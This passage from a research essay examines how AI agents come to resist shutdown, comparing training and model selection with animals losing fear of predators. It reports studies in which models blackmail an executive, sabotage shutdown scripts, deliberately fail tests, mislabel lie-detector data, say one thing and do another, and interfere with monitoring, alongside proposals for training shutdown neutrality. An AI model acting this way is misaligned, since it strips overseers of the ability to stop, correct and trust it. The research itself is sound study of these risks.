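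The kind of interruption matters as well as the rate. In the small model, ending a run removes all the remaining reward, while a correction that lets the agent continue may remove very little, so avoiding corrections should increase total reward less often. The balance of rewards also matters. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) trained small networks in a simulated world where people ask for water and an overseer network evaluates each learner's proposed actions. Balogh also examined a learner that can switch the overseer off during training, and derived how small the reward for care must be, relative to the learner's own reward, for the learner to do so. In the main policy experiments, Balogh computed the updates directly from the rules of the simulated world instead of sampling attempts. Learners that have to discover by trial that switching off an overseer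 increases their reward might switch it off less often.

Current language models resist less when the threat to them is milder. Zhang and colleagues found that self-preservation blocked the desired outcome in 24% of episodes when the agent faced deletion and in 12% when it faced only restrictions. This pattern need not come from being interrupted in training, since a model could also learn it from human stories.

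*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) varies the timing, length and number of overrides in simulated drone flights, but it measures their effect on navigation. To measure the effect of interruptions on self-protection, a developer could train copies of one language model, each with avoidable interruptions in a different share of attempts (0%, 1%, 5% or 20%), with and without warnings. Testing the copies on an unfamiliar kind of shutdown would show whether exposure to one kind of interruption preserves resistance to others, as the multipredator hypothesis proposes for prey exposed to one kind of predator.

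### Training indifference to the time of shutdown

Developers can also train directly for the response they want. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent does its work as well as it can for however long it runs, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. In this proposal, preferring an option means reliably choosing it, and having no preference means choosing at random.

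Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to change the probability of an early shutdown. In the small model, the possible loss *pR* no longer counts, leaving only the cost *c*, so disabling the switch isn't worthwhile at any interruption rate.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for this purpose. The agent plays a series of runs in which it collects coins and can choose how long each run lasts. Its reward for run number *i* is

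*λ*^(*n* − (*i* − 1) ÷ *k*) × (value of coins collected ÷ highest value possible in a run of that length)

where *k* is the number of available lengths, *n* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first three runs. In the fourth run, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9^1.5, or 0.85, while choosing the short one multiplies it by 0.9^(−1.5), or 1.17. The runs look identical to the agent, so it can't deliberately alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

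In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training prompts offered a good and a bad version of both a short and a long task. On new tasks of the same kind, training reduced Qwen's average probability of choosing a long option from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%.

In a harder test, the models could make a trade that training had not covered, accepting a lower score at every run length in return for a smaller risk of early shutdown. The average probability of making this trade fell from 62% before training to 30% afterward for Qwen, and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, the trade was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models, but afterward this was true on only about 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.

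A fully neutral agent would never take the offer, so the training only partly generalized. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which suggests that it learned a broader aversion than intended. Both tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently when it has tools and a long task to finish.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. He describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible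 result for the game length it chose. They acknowledge the difference and plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes another method. As Cullen and colleagues summarize it, the method trains an agent to act as if it could reject any shutdown request without penalty, and also to accept requests once someone makes them. The agent then has no reason to try to prevent a request.

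### Leaving threats out or training acceptance

Training an agent without interruptions and training it to accept them or be neutral about them could both produce an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. If the agent is never interrupted in training, its response to its first real shutdown depends on what it learned earlier and on how its training on other tasks generalizes, so a model that began with strong resistance may keep it. Training for acceptance or neutrality changes the response directly, so resistance should fall whatever its starting level, with the largest drop in situations similar to those in training.

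*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a reason not to rely on leaving shutdown out of training. Many goals can fit the same training equally well but favor different actions in situations it never covered. Suppose that, in a new situation, an agent can either shut down or move among *n* states that it can keep returning to. For any goal that favors shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states gives a goal that favors continuing. There are *n* possible swaps, so at least *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if *n* is 9. The proof assumes that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards.

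Thorstad rejects the further assumption that all these goals are equally likely. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and that it could similarly infer from related experience that it should honor shutdown requests. This is a good objection to the 90% figure, but the outcome depends on which experience the model generalizes from. Training that rewards finishing tasks despite obstacles could lead it to treat a shutdown request as another obstacle. Thorstad welcomes proposals to include shutdown requests in training.

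In one set of tests, Biyani and colleagues gave seven current models shutdown requests with no way to check who had sent them. In 77% of the 502 responses that disobeyed, the agent carried on with the task without explicitly refusing or postponing the shutdown, as one might expect if training had rewarded finishing work and taught it little about stopping. The models disobeyed most often when the request mentioned that their token budget was nearly used up. Kimi K3 responded to one such request by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Training that sets a budget and scores unfinished work as 0 could produce this reaction, but the experiment did not compare training methods.

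Training agents to accept interruption can also go too far. When Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped. Qwen had disobeyed 47.5% of the genuine requests on the command-line tasks, compared with 4% for Gemini. An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so the training also needs examples of requests the agent should ignore and a way for it to tell them from genuine ones.

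## How self-protection can arise without threats in training

Pretraining is an immediate problem for the acquisition claim, which holds that training without threats will not produce self-protection. Pretraining contains no threats, because a model only predicts text and no prediction helps it avoid being stopped. But people who fear death wrote most of that text, and some of it is stories about machines that fear being switched off. To predict such stories well, a model has to learn how their characters behave.

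A system could also come to protect itself without facing threats in training, either by generalizing from other habits that training rewards or by working out during a task that it can't finish if someone stops it.

### Learning from stories about machines

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), researchers gave AI agents access to a fictional company's email, where the agents learned that an executive planned to shut them down. Several models tried to blackmail the executive. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

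Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail in a longer technical post, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Anthropic's training in good behavior might have accidentally encouraged it, its training in other skills might have generalized badly, or its safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the gap was mostly responsible. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary conversations without tools, so it taught them little about how to behave as agents. On this account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with what it predicts an AI character would do. Kutasov and colleagues think these predictions most likely come from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI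 models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

Two experiments support this explanation. In one, which gave the model a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behavior partly to the character Claude, with less effect on how the model expects other AIs to behave.

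In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model fresh from pretraining on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI behaves well. They then trained it on ordinary conversations and compared it with a model that had not been trained on the stories. The stories significantly reduced misbehavior, although the researchers had not written them to be about blackmail or to resemble the tests. A larger set combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on this set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

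These results show that text about AI characters can change how a model responds to the threat of shutdown, but science fiction may not have caused the original behavior, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A more direct test would be to pretrain two small models, one with stories about rebellious machines and one without, and then give both the same later training.

The evidence against the other two explanations is also limited. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehavior declined during reinforcement learning, even in the model without the special documents. But they chose that experiment's tasks to teach harmlessness, so the result can't rule out that training on coding or other skills encouraged the behavior in Claude 4.

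### What the corrective training changed

Training the model on scenarios like the tests, using only examples in which the AI behaved well, reduced the average rate of misbehavior across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this data achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of scenarios modeled on the tests. The quality of the answers mattered most. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

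The improvement from the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, and models that started out better behaved stayed better behaved. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. This is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because their training included scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

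A model can stop blackmailing people and still protect itself in milder ways. Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation in 61% of episodes with Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the highest rates in their benchmark. The model mostly argued and delayed, and it almost never acted covertly or interfered with the planned step. In 43% of these cases, it handed the decision back to the person who had delegated it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be reasonable.

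### Always a recent arrival

Imitation has a counterpart in animals that learn fear from one another. Psychologists have found that laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys, which are not afraid of snakes at first, can become afraid after watching wild-born monkeys react to one, even if the snake doesn't hurt them. In a species that learns this way, animals born in a predator-free haven could acquire some wariness from founders that grew up among predators.

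A pretrained language model resembles these young animals, except that it learns from written accounts of fear. This is one reason to compare it to a recent arrival from the mainland rather than to an animal whose ancestors spent thousands of years on an island. Another is that developers usually pretrain each new generation of models from random parameters on human text, so the effects of isolation don't accumulate across generations. Each generation starts with whatever it learns about danger from that text, which now includes reports of AI systems resisting shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by experimenting on models pretrained before Anthropic's blackmail study.

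Training new models only on text from earlier models would be closer to the isolation of an island. But it would not guarantee isolation either, because the experiment with the owl-related trait showed that one generation of models can pass a trait to the next even through lists of numbers.

### A simulation in which agents can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, also trace self-protection to human text. They argue that people's writing about decisions and resources reflects survival habits shaped by evolution, and that models absorb these habits by learning to predict that writing. In their simulation, agents move around a grid, lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can share energy or kill one another for it. The instructions explain these rules but give the agents no goal.

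In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Human text evidently contains examples of generosity as well as self-protection, and later training may influence which of them a model shows.

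The agents had no task, so they could not have attacked to complete one. This makes imitation a more likely explanation than instrumental reasoning, although a model could also infer from the rules that it was supposed to survive.

Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The researchers interpret GPT-4o's decline as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct and not game-playing. But the model may instead adopt whatever role the instructions suggest. Every attack rate is also a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-4o's about 8% of the time.

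In another experiment, the agents had 20 steps to fetch a treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, four models complied in only 33% of trials. The models that still always complied got only about half as far as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. An agent that expected to die on the way had no reason to set out, even if it cared only about the treasure. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a survival habit from a sensible judgment that the task was impossible.

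### Cheating that spreads to other behavior

Training on one habit can change behavior that seems unrelated to it. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on conversations in which an assistant cheats at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry or simple code, by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The models then cheated at new tasks, and one of them, GPT-4.1, also began to avoid shutdown.

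The essay *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* suggests that models in such experiments infer what role they are supposed to play. A character that cheats in every example might also misbehave in other ways. The essay's best evidence is that Anthropic researchers could stop a similar spread of misbehavior by changing what the prompt told the model about the bad behavior. If this explanation is right, the result depends partly on imitation, since the examples of cheating led the model to adopt a character it had learned in pretraining.

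Reinforcement learning may spread misbehavior less. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Both learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often on some unfamiliar tasks. But their scores stayed close to zero on six tests of more serious misbehavior, such as sabotage. The one exception was that Kimi sometimes interfered with monitoring, as it had before the training.

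Both models did become broadly misaligned after training on written examples of bad behavior, so copying examples may spread misbehavior more readily than earning rewards for it does. Yudelson and Ivanov caution that their training may have been too short or too focused on software to have a broader effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used other tasks in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the models in that study cheated consistently but became more broadly misaligned only in some runs.

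A narrower kind of generalization would be enough to produce resistance to shutdown. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding mostly rewards correct final answers. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, proposes that this may teach models to work around anything that keeps them from the answer, including an instruction (Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*).

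As Chin points out, some persistence is necessary, because an agent that gives up at the first setback can't complete a long project. Testing the same model for resistance before and after this kind of training would show whether the proposal is right.

Similar side effects occur in animals when traits share genes. Sheep that breeders selected for fertility also changed in temperament, although they became calmer rather than more defensive. Santa Catalina's rattlesnakes may be a closer match, if Hayes and colleagues are right that grazing animals made them more defensive.

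### When training rewards the means

A reward function learned from people's choices can reward the means to a goal as well as the goal itself. Marklund and colleagues show that this can badly mislead an agent.

In their simplest example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state where it earns nothing. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability *ε* at each step and reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1. From there it can move on to the goal, which is worth *M*, and then it returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep repeating this cycle, which gives

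average reward per step = *ε*(*M* − 1) ÷ (1 + 2*ε*)

With *ε* = 0.01 and *M* = 100, the average is about 0.97. Suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5 because people know it leads to the goal. An agent that stays there collects 5 at every step. An agent that keeps going to the goal averages (0.01 × 5 + 0.01 × 100) ÷ 1.02, or about 1.03. Training on the learned reward therefore favors an agent that stops just short of the goal and loses 1 at every step by the true measure.

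Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Agents trained on a reward learned from people's choices climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that people want to shut down. If the learned reward includes credit for steps toward shutdown, the agent can earn more by staying on and repeating those steps. Suppose shutting down earns 100 and each preparatory step, such as saving a file, earns 5. An agent that takes 50 extra preparatory steps earns an extra 250. A penalty of more than 5 per step would remove the incentive. This is an argument, not an experimental result.

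Training an agent to shut itself down isn't strictly threat-free, because the agent's behavior determines when it shuts down. But the same mistake could occur without any shutdown, for example if the learned reward were higher for keeping backups or access to files. Zhang and colleagues found that agents showed self-preservation most often when deciding whether to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of those episodes. We would expect this if training had rewarded keeping these resources, but agents could also protect their access because they need it for the task.

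Marklund and colleagues note that biologists use the same idea to explain why animals evolved to desire food and play, which contribute to reproduction only indirectly. Fear of predators may have evolved the same way, since animals don't have to understand how staying alive helps them reproduce.

### Working out that shutdown prevents success

If the coffee argument is right, a system that can plan may protect itself without a habit of doing so. This has no close counterpart among island animals. A Wyoming moose became wary of wolves after losing a calf, whereas a language model can read about a planned shutdown in its instructions and respond in the same run.

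Palisade tested models on a series of math problems. Partway through, a model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions. In later tests, clearer instructions reduced resistance in most models but didn't eliminate it, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

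Resistance also rose when Palisade told models they would never run again. Zhang and colleagues describe this effect as modest and limited to models that already resisted. Chin reports that in Apollo Research's tests, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable oversight more often when its instructions strongly emphasized a goal, in about 5% of tests compared with less than 1% when they didn't.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that Palisade's instructions were unclear. Palisade had told the models to solve all the problems and to let themselves be shut down, but not which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs under each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would trigger the shutdown, so even stopping to save its work counted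 as a failure.

| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. Gemini's reasoning pointed to a further problem with the test. The model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply without an advance instruction, and in 89% of those where it failed to comply despite an instruction to allow shutdown.

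Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance in this test better than a survival drive does. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. In their version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own.

The results are good evidence against an overriding drive to survive, but they don't refute the coffee argument. A model that resists shutdown so it can finish its math problems is doing what the argument predicts, and a model that complies when told that shutdown comes first may follow the same reasoning but give the instruction more weight. Commenters on the post disagreed about how worrying this is. Some thought clear priorities could solve most of the problem, while others expected instructions to prevent only the kinds of resistance their writers had foreseen.

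In one version of Anthropic's blackmail test, the models had no explicit goal and their planned replacement would pursue the same aims. Most still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from the study quoted by a commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. This is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task, because shutdown posed no obvious threat to any goal. Some models appealed directly to self-preservation, which could be imitation. Others doubted that the replacement would really have the same aims, which could reflect suspicion of the setup.

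### Protecting itself or protecting the task

The SURVIVAL benchmark comes closest to separating these motives. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision that affects the agent itself, such as whether to file a safety report that will get it deactivated. In the main scenarios, the person then stays silent, so the outcome depends on the agent. An AI judge rates the agent's behavior, and a fixed set of rules checks its recorded actions for the necessary step. The agent did not take that step in 70% of the episodes with self-preservation.

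Checking the record matters because agents often promised to take a step and never took it. Their statements matched their actions in only 43% of the episodes with self-preservation.

Zhang and colleagues identified eight features of a situation that might encourage self-preservation. They wrote 12 scenarios that contained all eight and then changed one feature at a time. With all eight present, the agents' self-preservation prevented the necessary step in 24% of episodes. Agents showed self-preservation and cited their own fate as the reason in 10% of episodes, and cited the task as the reason in 12%. The table gives the changes from these rates in percentage points.

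| Change to the scenario | Step prevented | Cites own fate | Cites the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| The work can go on without the agent | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| The step happens unless the agent blocks it | −8 | +9 | −3 |
| The person gives more detailed instructions | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| The person puts people at risk first | −7 | +1 | −6 |
| The scenario exaggerates the consequences | −6 | −1 | −4 |
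| A better successor is available | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| An outside reviewer will see the full record | −4 | 0 | −3 |

In the first column, every change except the last two is statistically significant. In the other columns, changes of at least 4 points are.

When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, they cited their own fate less often as a reason for resisting, but they cited the task no less often. Arranging for the work to continue without them reduced the resistance that cited the task, but not the resistance that cited their own fate. This suggests that agents resist for at least two reasons, and that a remedy for one may do little about the other.

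To avoid relying on the agents' stated reasons, Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that differed only in who would bear the consequences of a decision. In one comparison, agents labeled transcripts for training a lie detector. They mislabeled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In another, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing. Unclear instructions can't easily explain these differences, because the decision was the same in both versions of each scenario.

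In a third comparison, agents tried to save an ordinary software tool in 64% of episodes when a budget cut threatened it, and tried to save themselves in 51% when the cut threatened them. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that agents put their own survival first.

### Staged tests and stable tendencies

Many of these tests are contrived. In its blackmail study, Anthropic deliberately left the agents no way to achieve their goals except blackmail, and it said in 2025 that it knew of no cases of this behavior in real use. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, or play the character that a scenario suggests. Zhang and colleagues think Qwen3.8-27B may have been playing its assigned role, because its reasoning kept returning to the goal in its instructions.

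Recognizing a test does not reliably stop self-preservation. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B called the situation a probable test in at least 95% of the episodes with saved reasoning, yet showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of them, respectively. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. In Anthropic's earlier study, however, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The effect of recognizing a test evidently depends on the model or the test.

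The ShutdownMod experiments used more ordinary situations, including real coding sessions between developers and AI agents. In their main tests, Biyani and colleagues let the agents check whether a shutdown request came from an authorized operator. Across 63,000 trials, agents disobeyed 0.8% of requests on software repair tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in the sessions with real developers.

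Agents usually disobeyed more often when they couldn't check whether a request was genuine. On the command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 disobeyed 23% of the requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could. Some of what looks like self-protection is therefore reasonable doubt about who is giving the order. But doubt can't explain all of it, because in the real developer sessions, 61% of the disobedient responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

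Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested in both studies, showed self-preservation in 64% of SURVAIVAL episodes but disobeyed at most 1.1% of verifiable shutdown requests in any ShutdownMod setting. The studies measure different things, since SURVAIVAL counts hesitation and covers many decisions besides shutdown, but such a large gap would be surprising if the model's tendency to resist were about equally strong across situations. Within SURVAIVAL, though, the differences between models were fairly consistent. The models' ranking on the 12 main scenarios and their variants was similar to their ranking on the other 34 (correlation 0.74).

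None of these studies establishes that the models' training was free of threats, since time limits and budgets can also act as interruptions. Olmo 3.1 32B, one of the models in SURVAIVAL, would be useful for tracing the cause of the resistance. Its developer, Ai2, publishes the training data and intermediate versions, so researchers could run the same tests on each version. Resistance that is already present when the model first learns to use tools would point to imitation. If it grows during reinforcement learning that contains no avoidable interruptions, generalization is more likely. If it disappears whenever another agent can finish the work, the model is probably reasoning about its task.

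## Domestication and the selection of models by their developers

Developers select models as well as train them. A company may train several candidates, release the one that does best in its tests, build successors from it and later withdraw it. Withdrawal doesn't update the model's parameters, so the model learns nothing from it. But it does change which models are in use, much as hawks change a finch population by eating some of the birds, even though the eaten birds learn nothing.

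Developers' selection of models is closer to evolution than parameter updates are. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ, people copy or adopt some of them more than others, and later systems resemble earlier ones. Developers often modify an existing model, and even when they start from random parameters, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked well.

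How much successors inherit depends on how developers make them. Suppose a company's candidate models resist shutdown in 20% of tests on average, and the company builds on those that resist in 10%. If successors inherit half the difference, they will resist in about 15% of tests. But models trained the same way can differ by chance, as they did in Soubki and colleagues' experiment with hints. If the candidates differed only by chance and the company trains the successors from scratch, the successors will inherit none of the improvement and return to 20%.

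A model can therefore go through threat-free training and still belong to a line of models that is under selection for or against self-protection.

### Animals that live with people

People often keep predators away from the animals around them, and they control the breeding of some. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* (Geffroy, Sadoul and colleagues, 2020) combines 173 studies of how such animals' defenses change over generations. Seven of the studies covered animals in urban areas, 59 covered captive animals and 107 covered domesticated animals. Together they supplied 1,049 average values for behavioral and physiological antipredator traits. Animals counted as domesticated if people raised them for production or selected them for some purpose, and as captive if people only raised them.

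They put all the traits on a common scale and fitted a curve of this form:

average trait after *x* generations = final level + *k* × *a*^*x*

Here *k* is the total decline, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining decline left after each generation. Most of the loss therefore happens early. Domesticated animals reached their lowest level after about 30 generations and urban animals after about 90.

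Breeding may not explain all of this threefold difference. Urban animals can get used to people, grow up less fearful because of their surroundings, or descend from bold individuals that moved to the city. Geffroy and colleagues think the early decline in urban animals was too fast for genetic change alone to explain.

For AI, the more useful comparison is between domesticated and captive animals. Both live without most predators, but people selectively breed only the domesticated ones. Captivity is therefore closer to training without threats, while domestication is closer to a developer choosing between models. The decline in antipredator behavior among captive animals was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the study can't establish how much selective breeding adds.

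The researchers also left out dogs, because breeds differ so much, and excluded 90 averages from animals bred to be more fearful or aggressive. Their results therefore describe what happens when breeders want calm animals or have no preference, and don't show that human control always produces calm ones.

Variation between individuals seemed to rise and then fall, although this pattern was significant only for domesticated animals. Geffroy and colleagues suggest that fearful and fearless animals both survive once predators are gone, and that breeding for docility then gradually removes the fearful ones. Domesticated populations still contained both kinds when the average stopped falling, at about 30 generations.

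Part of the early rise may come from the measure itself, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If the average falls from 10 to 5 while the standard deviation stays at 2, the measure doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the animals vary by the same amount. A falling average can't explain the measure's later decline.

### Foxes bred for friendliness

The best-known experiment in breeding for tameness began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, in the Soviet Union. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that Belyaev's team started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. In each generation, the team bred only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females, choosing animals that whined and wagged their tails at an experimenter. Some foxes were significantly tamer by the sixth generation, according to the teaching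 guide *Fear and Foxes*.

This speed is unsurprising given the breeder's equation. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20% of females average 1.40, so the parents average 1.73. With an illustrative heritability of 0.3, each generation would be 0.3 × 1.73 = 0.52 standard deviations tamer than the last. After six generations, only about one in 1,000 of the original foxes would have been as tame as the new average.

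Breeders judged the foxes by their behavior, but the animals' physiology changed too. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, describes a comparison of ordinary farm foxes with foxes from a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations. The selected foxes had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood before and after people caught and restrained them. Each group had fewer than 20 animals, but the result suggests that the selected foxes were less afraid, not just less likely to show fear.

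The farm-fox experiment began with foxes that fur farmers had already bred in captivity for about 50 years, according to *Human Social Evolution*. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) trace these foxes to eastern Canada and argue that people have overstated the experiment's conclusions. If the foxes were already partly tame, selection would take longer to tame a wild animal than the experiment suggests.

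However, most of the founders still reacted to people with fear or aggression, so the experiment remains good evidence that selection made the foxes tamer. Much of the dispute concerns floppy ears, curly tails and other traits that supposedly come with tameness. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls Lord and colleagues' criteria for such traits too restrictive.

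*Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* infers from the rapid early response that selection acted on genetic variation already present in the founders. A developer choosing between models also depends on existing differences. If all the candidates resist shutdown about equally, the choice will do little to reduce that resistance.

### Whether competition favors selfish AI

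Hendrycks expects selection between AI systems to work against their makers by favoring "selfish" behavior, which he defines as behavior that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. In his scenario, companies and armed forces hand more and more decisions to AI because those that don't will lose to rivals. Agents with weak constraints, such as not getting caught breaking the law, then outperform agents with strict ones, such as never breaking it, because they have more options.

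He also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. People could inspect the rules of the chess program Deep Blue, whereas language models acquire abilities their developers neither planned nor predicted. This is evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that self-protective systems have spread faster than others.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. People kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack them, and many breeds are gentle as a result. Selfishness is expected only when selection is blind, meaning nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Animals that choose their own mates in a haven don't meet this standard, but today's AI systems do, because people decide which ones to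 develop, release and discard.

Boudry and Friederich argue that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select them for lethality just as some breeders select dogs for aggression. They also argue that competition doesn't have to reward danger. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators set standards.

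This is a strong reply to the claim that competition alone makes AI selfish. The airline comparison is less reassuring, because customers and regulators can see a plane crash and react to it, but they may have nothing to react to if a model hides its resistance to shutdown.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continued the debate in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think current research is moving toward ecosystem scenarios.

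They also doubt that human breeding would keep AI under control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarizes their reason: farmers bred animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape control.

Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability without making them harder to control. But a chess program doesn't play better by learning about the people who run it, whereas a general-purpose agent needs that knowledge for ordinary work and could also use it to avoid shutdown.

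Another disagreement is over who does the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry. They argue that platforms may favor models that hold users' attention or evade filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different aims also bred medieval crops and dogs, and that this variety makes it less likely that one type of AI will take over.

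That is true of traits that only some users want. But people with very different aims may all prefer an agent that keeps going until the job is done. If this persistence also makes agents resist shutdown, these people could all be selecting for that resistance without meaning to.

Boudry published a shorter version of his criticisms in PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behavior, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. They called for regulation now, given the possible harm. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers may see only surface behavior, but notes that people bred dogs successfully for millennia without understanding genetics. He objects to the appeal to precaution because blocking a technology can also do harm, as he thinks opposition to nuclear power has done.

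### What breeders can't see

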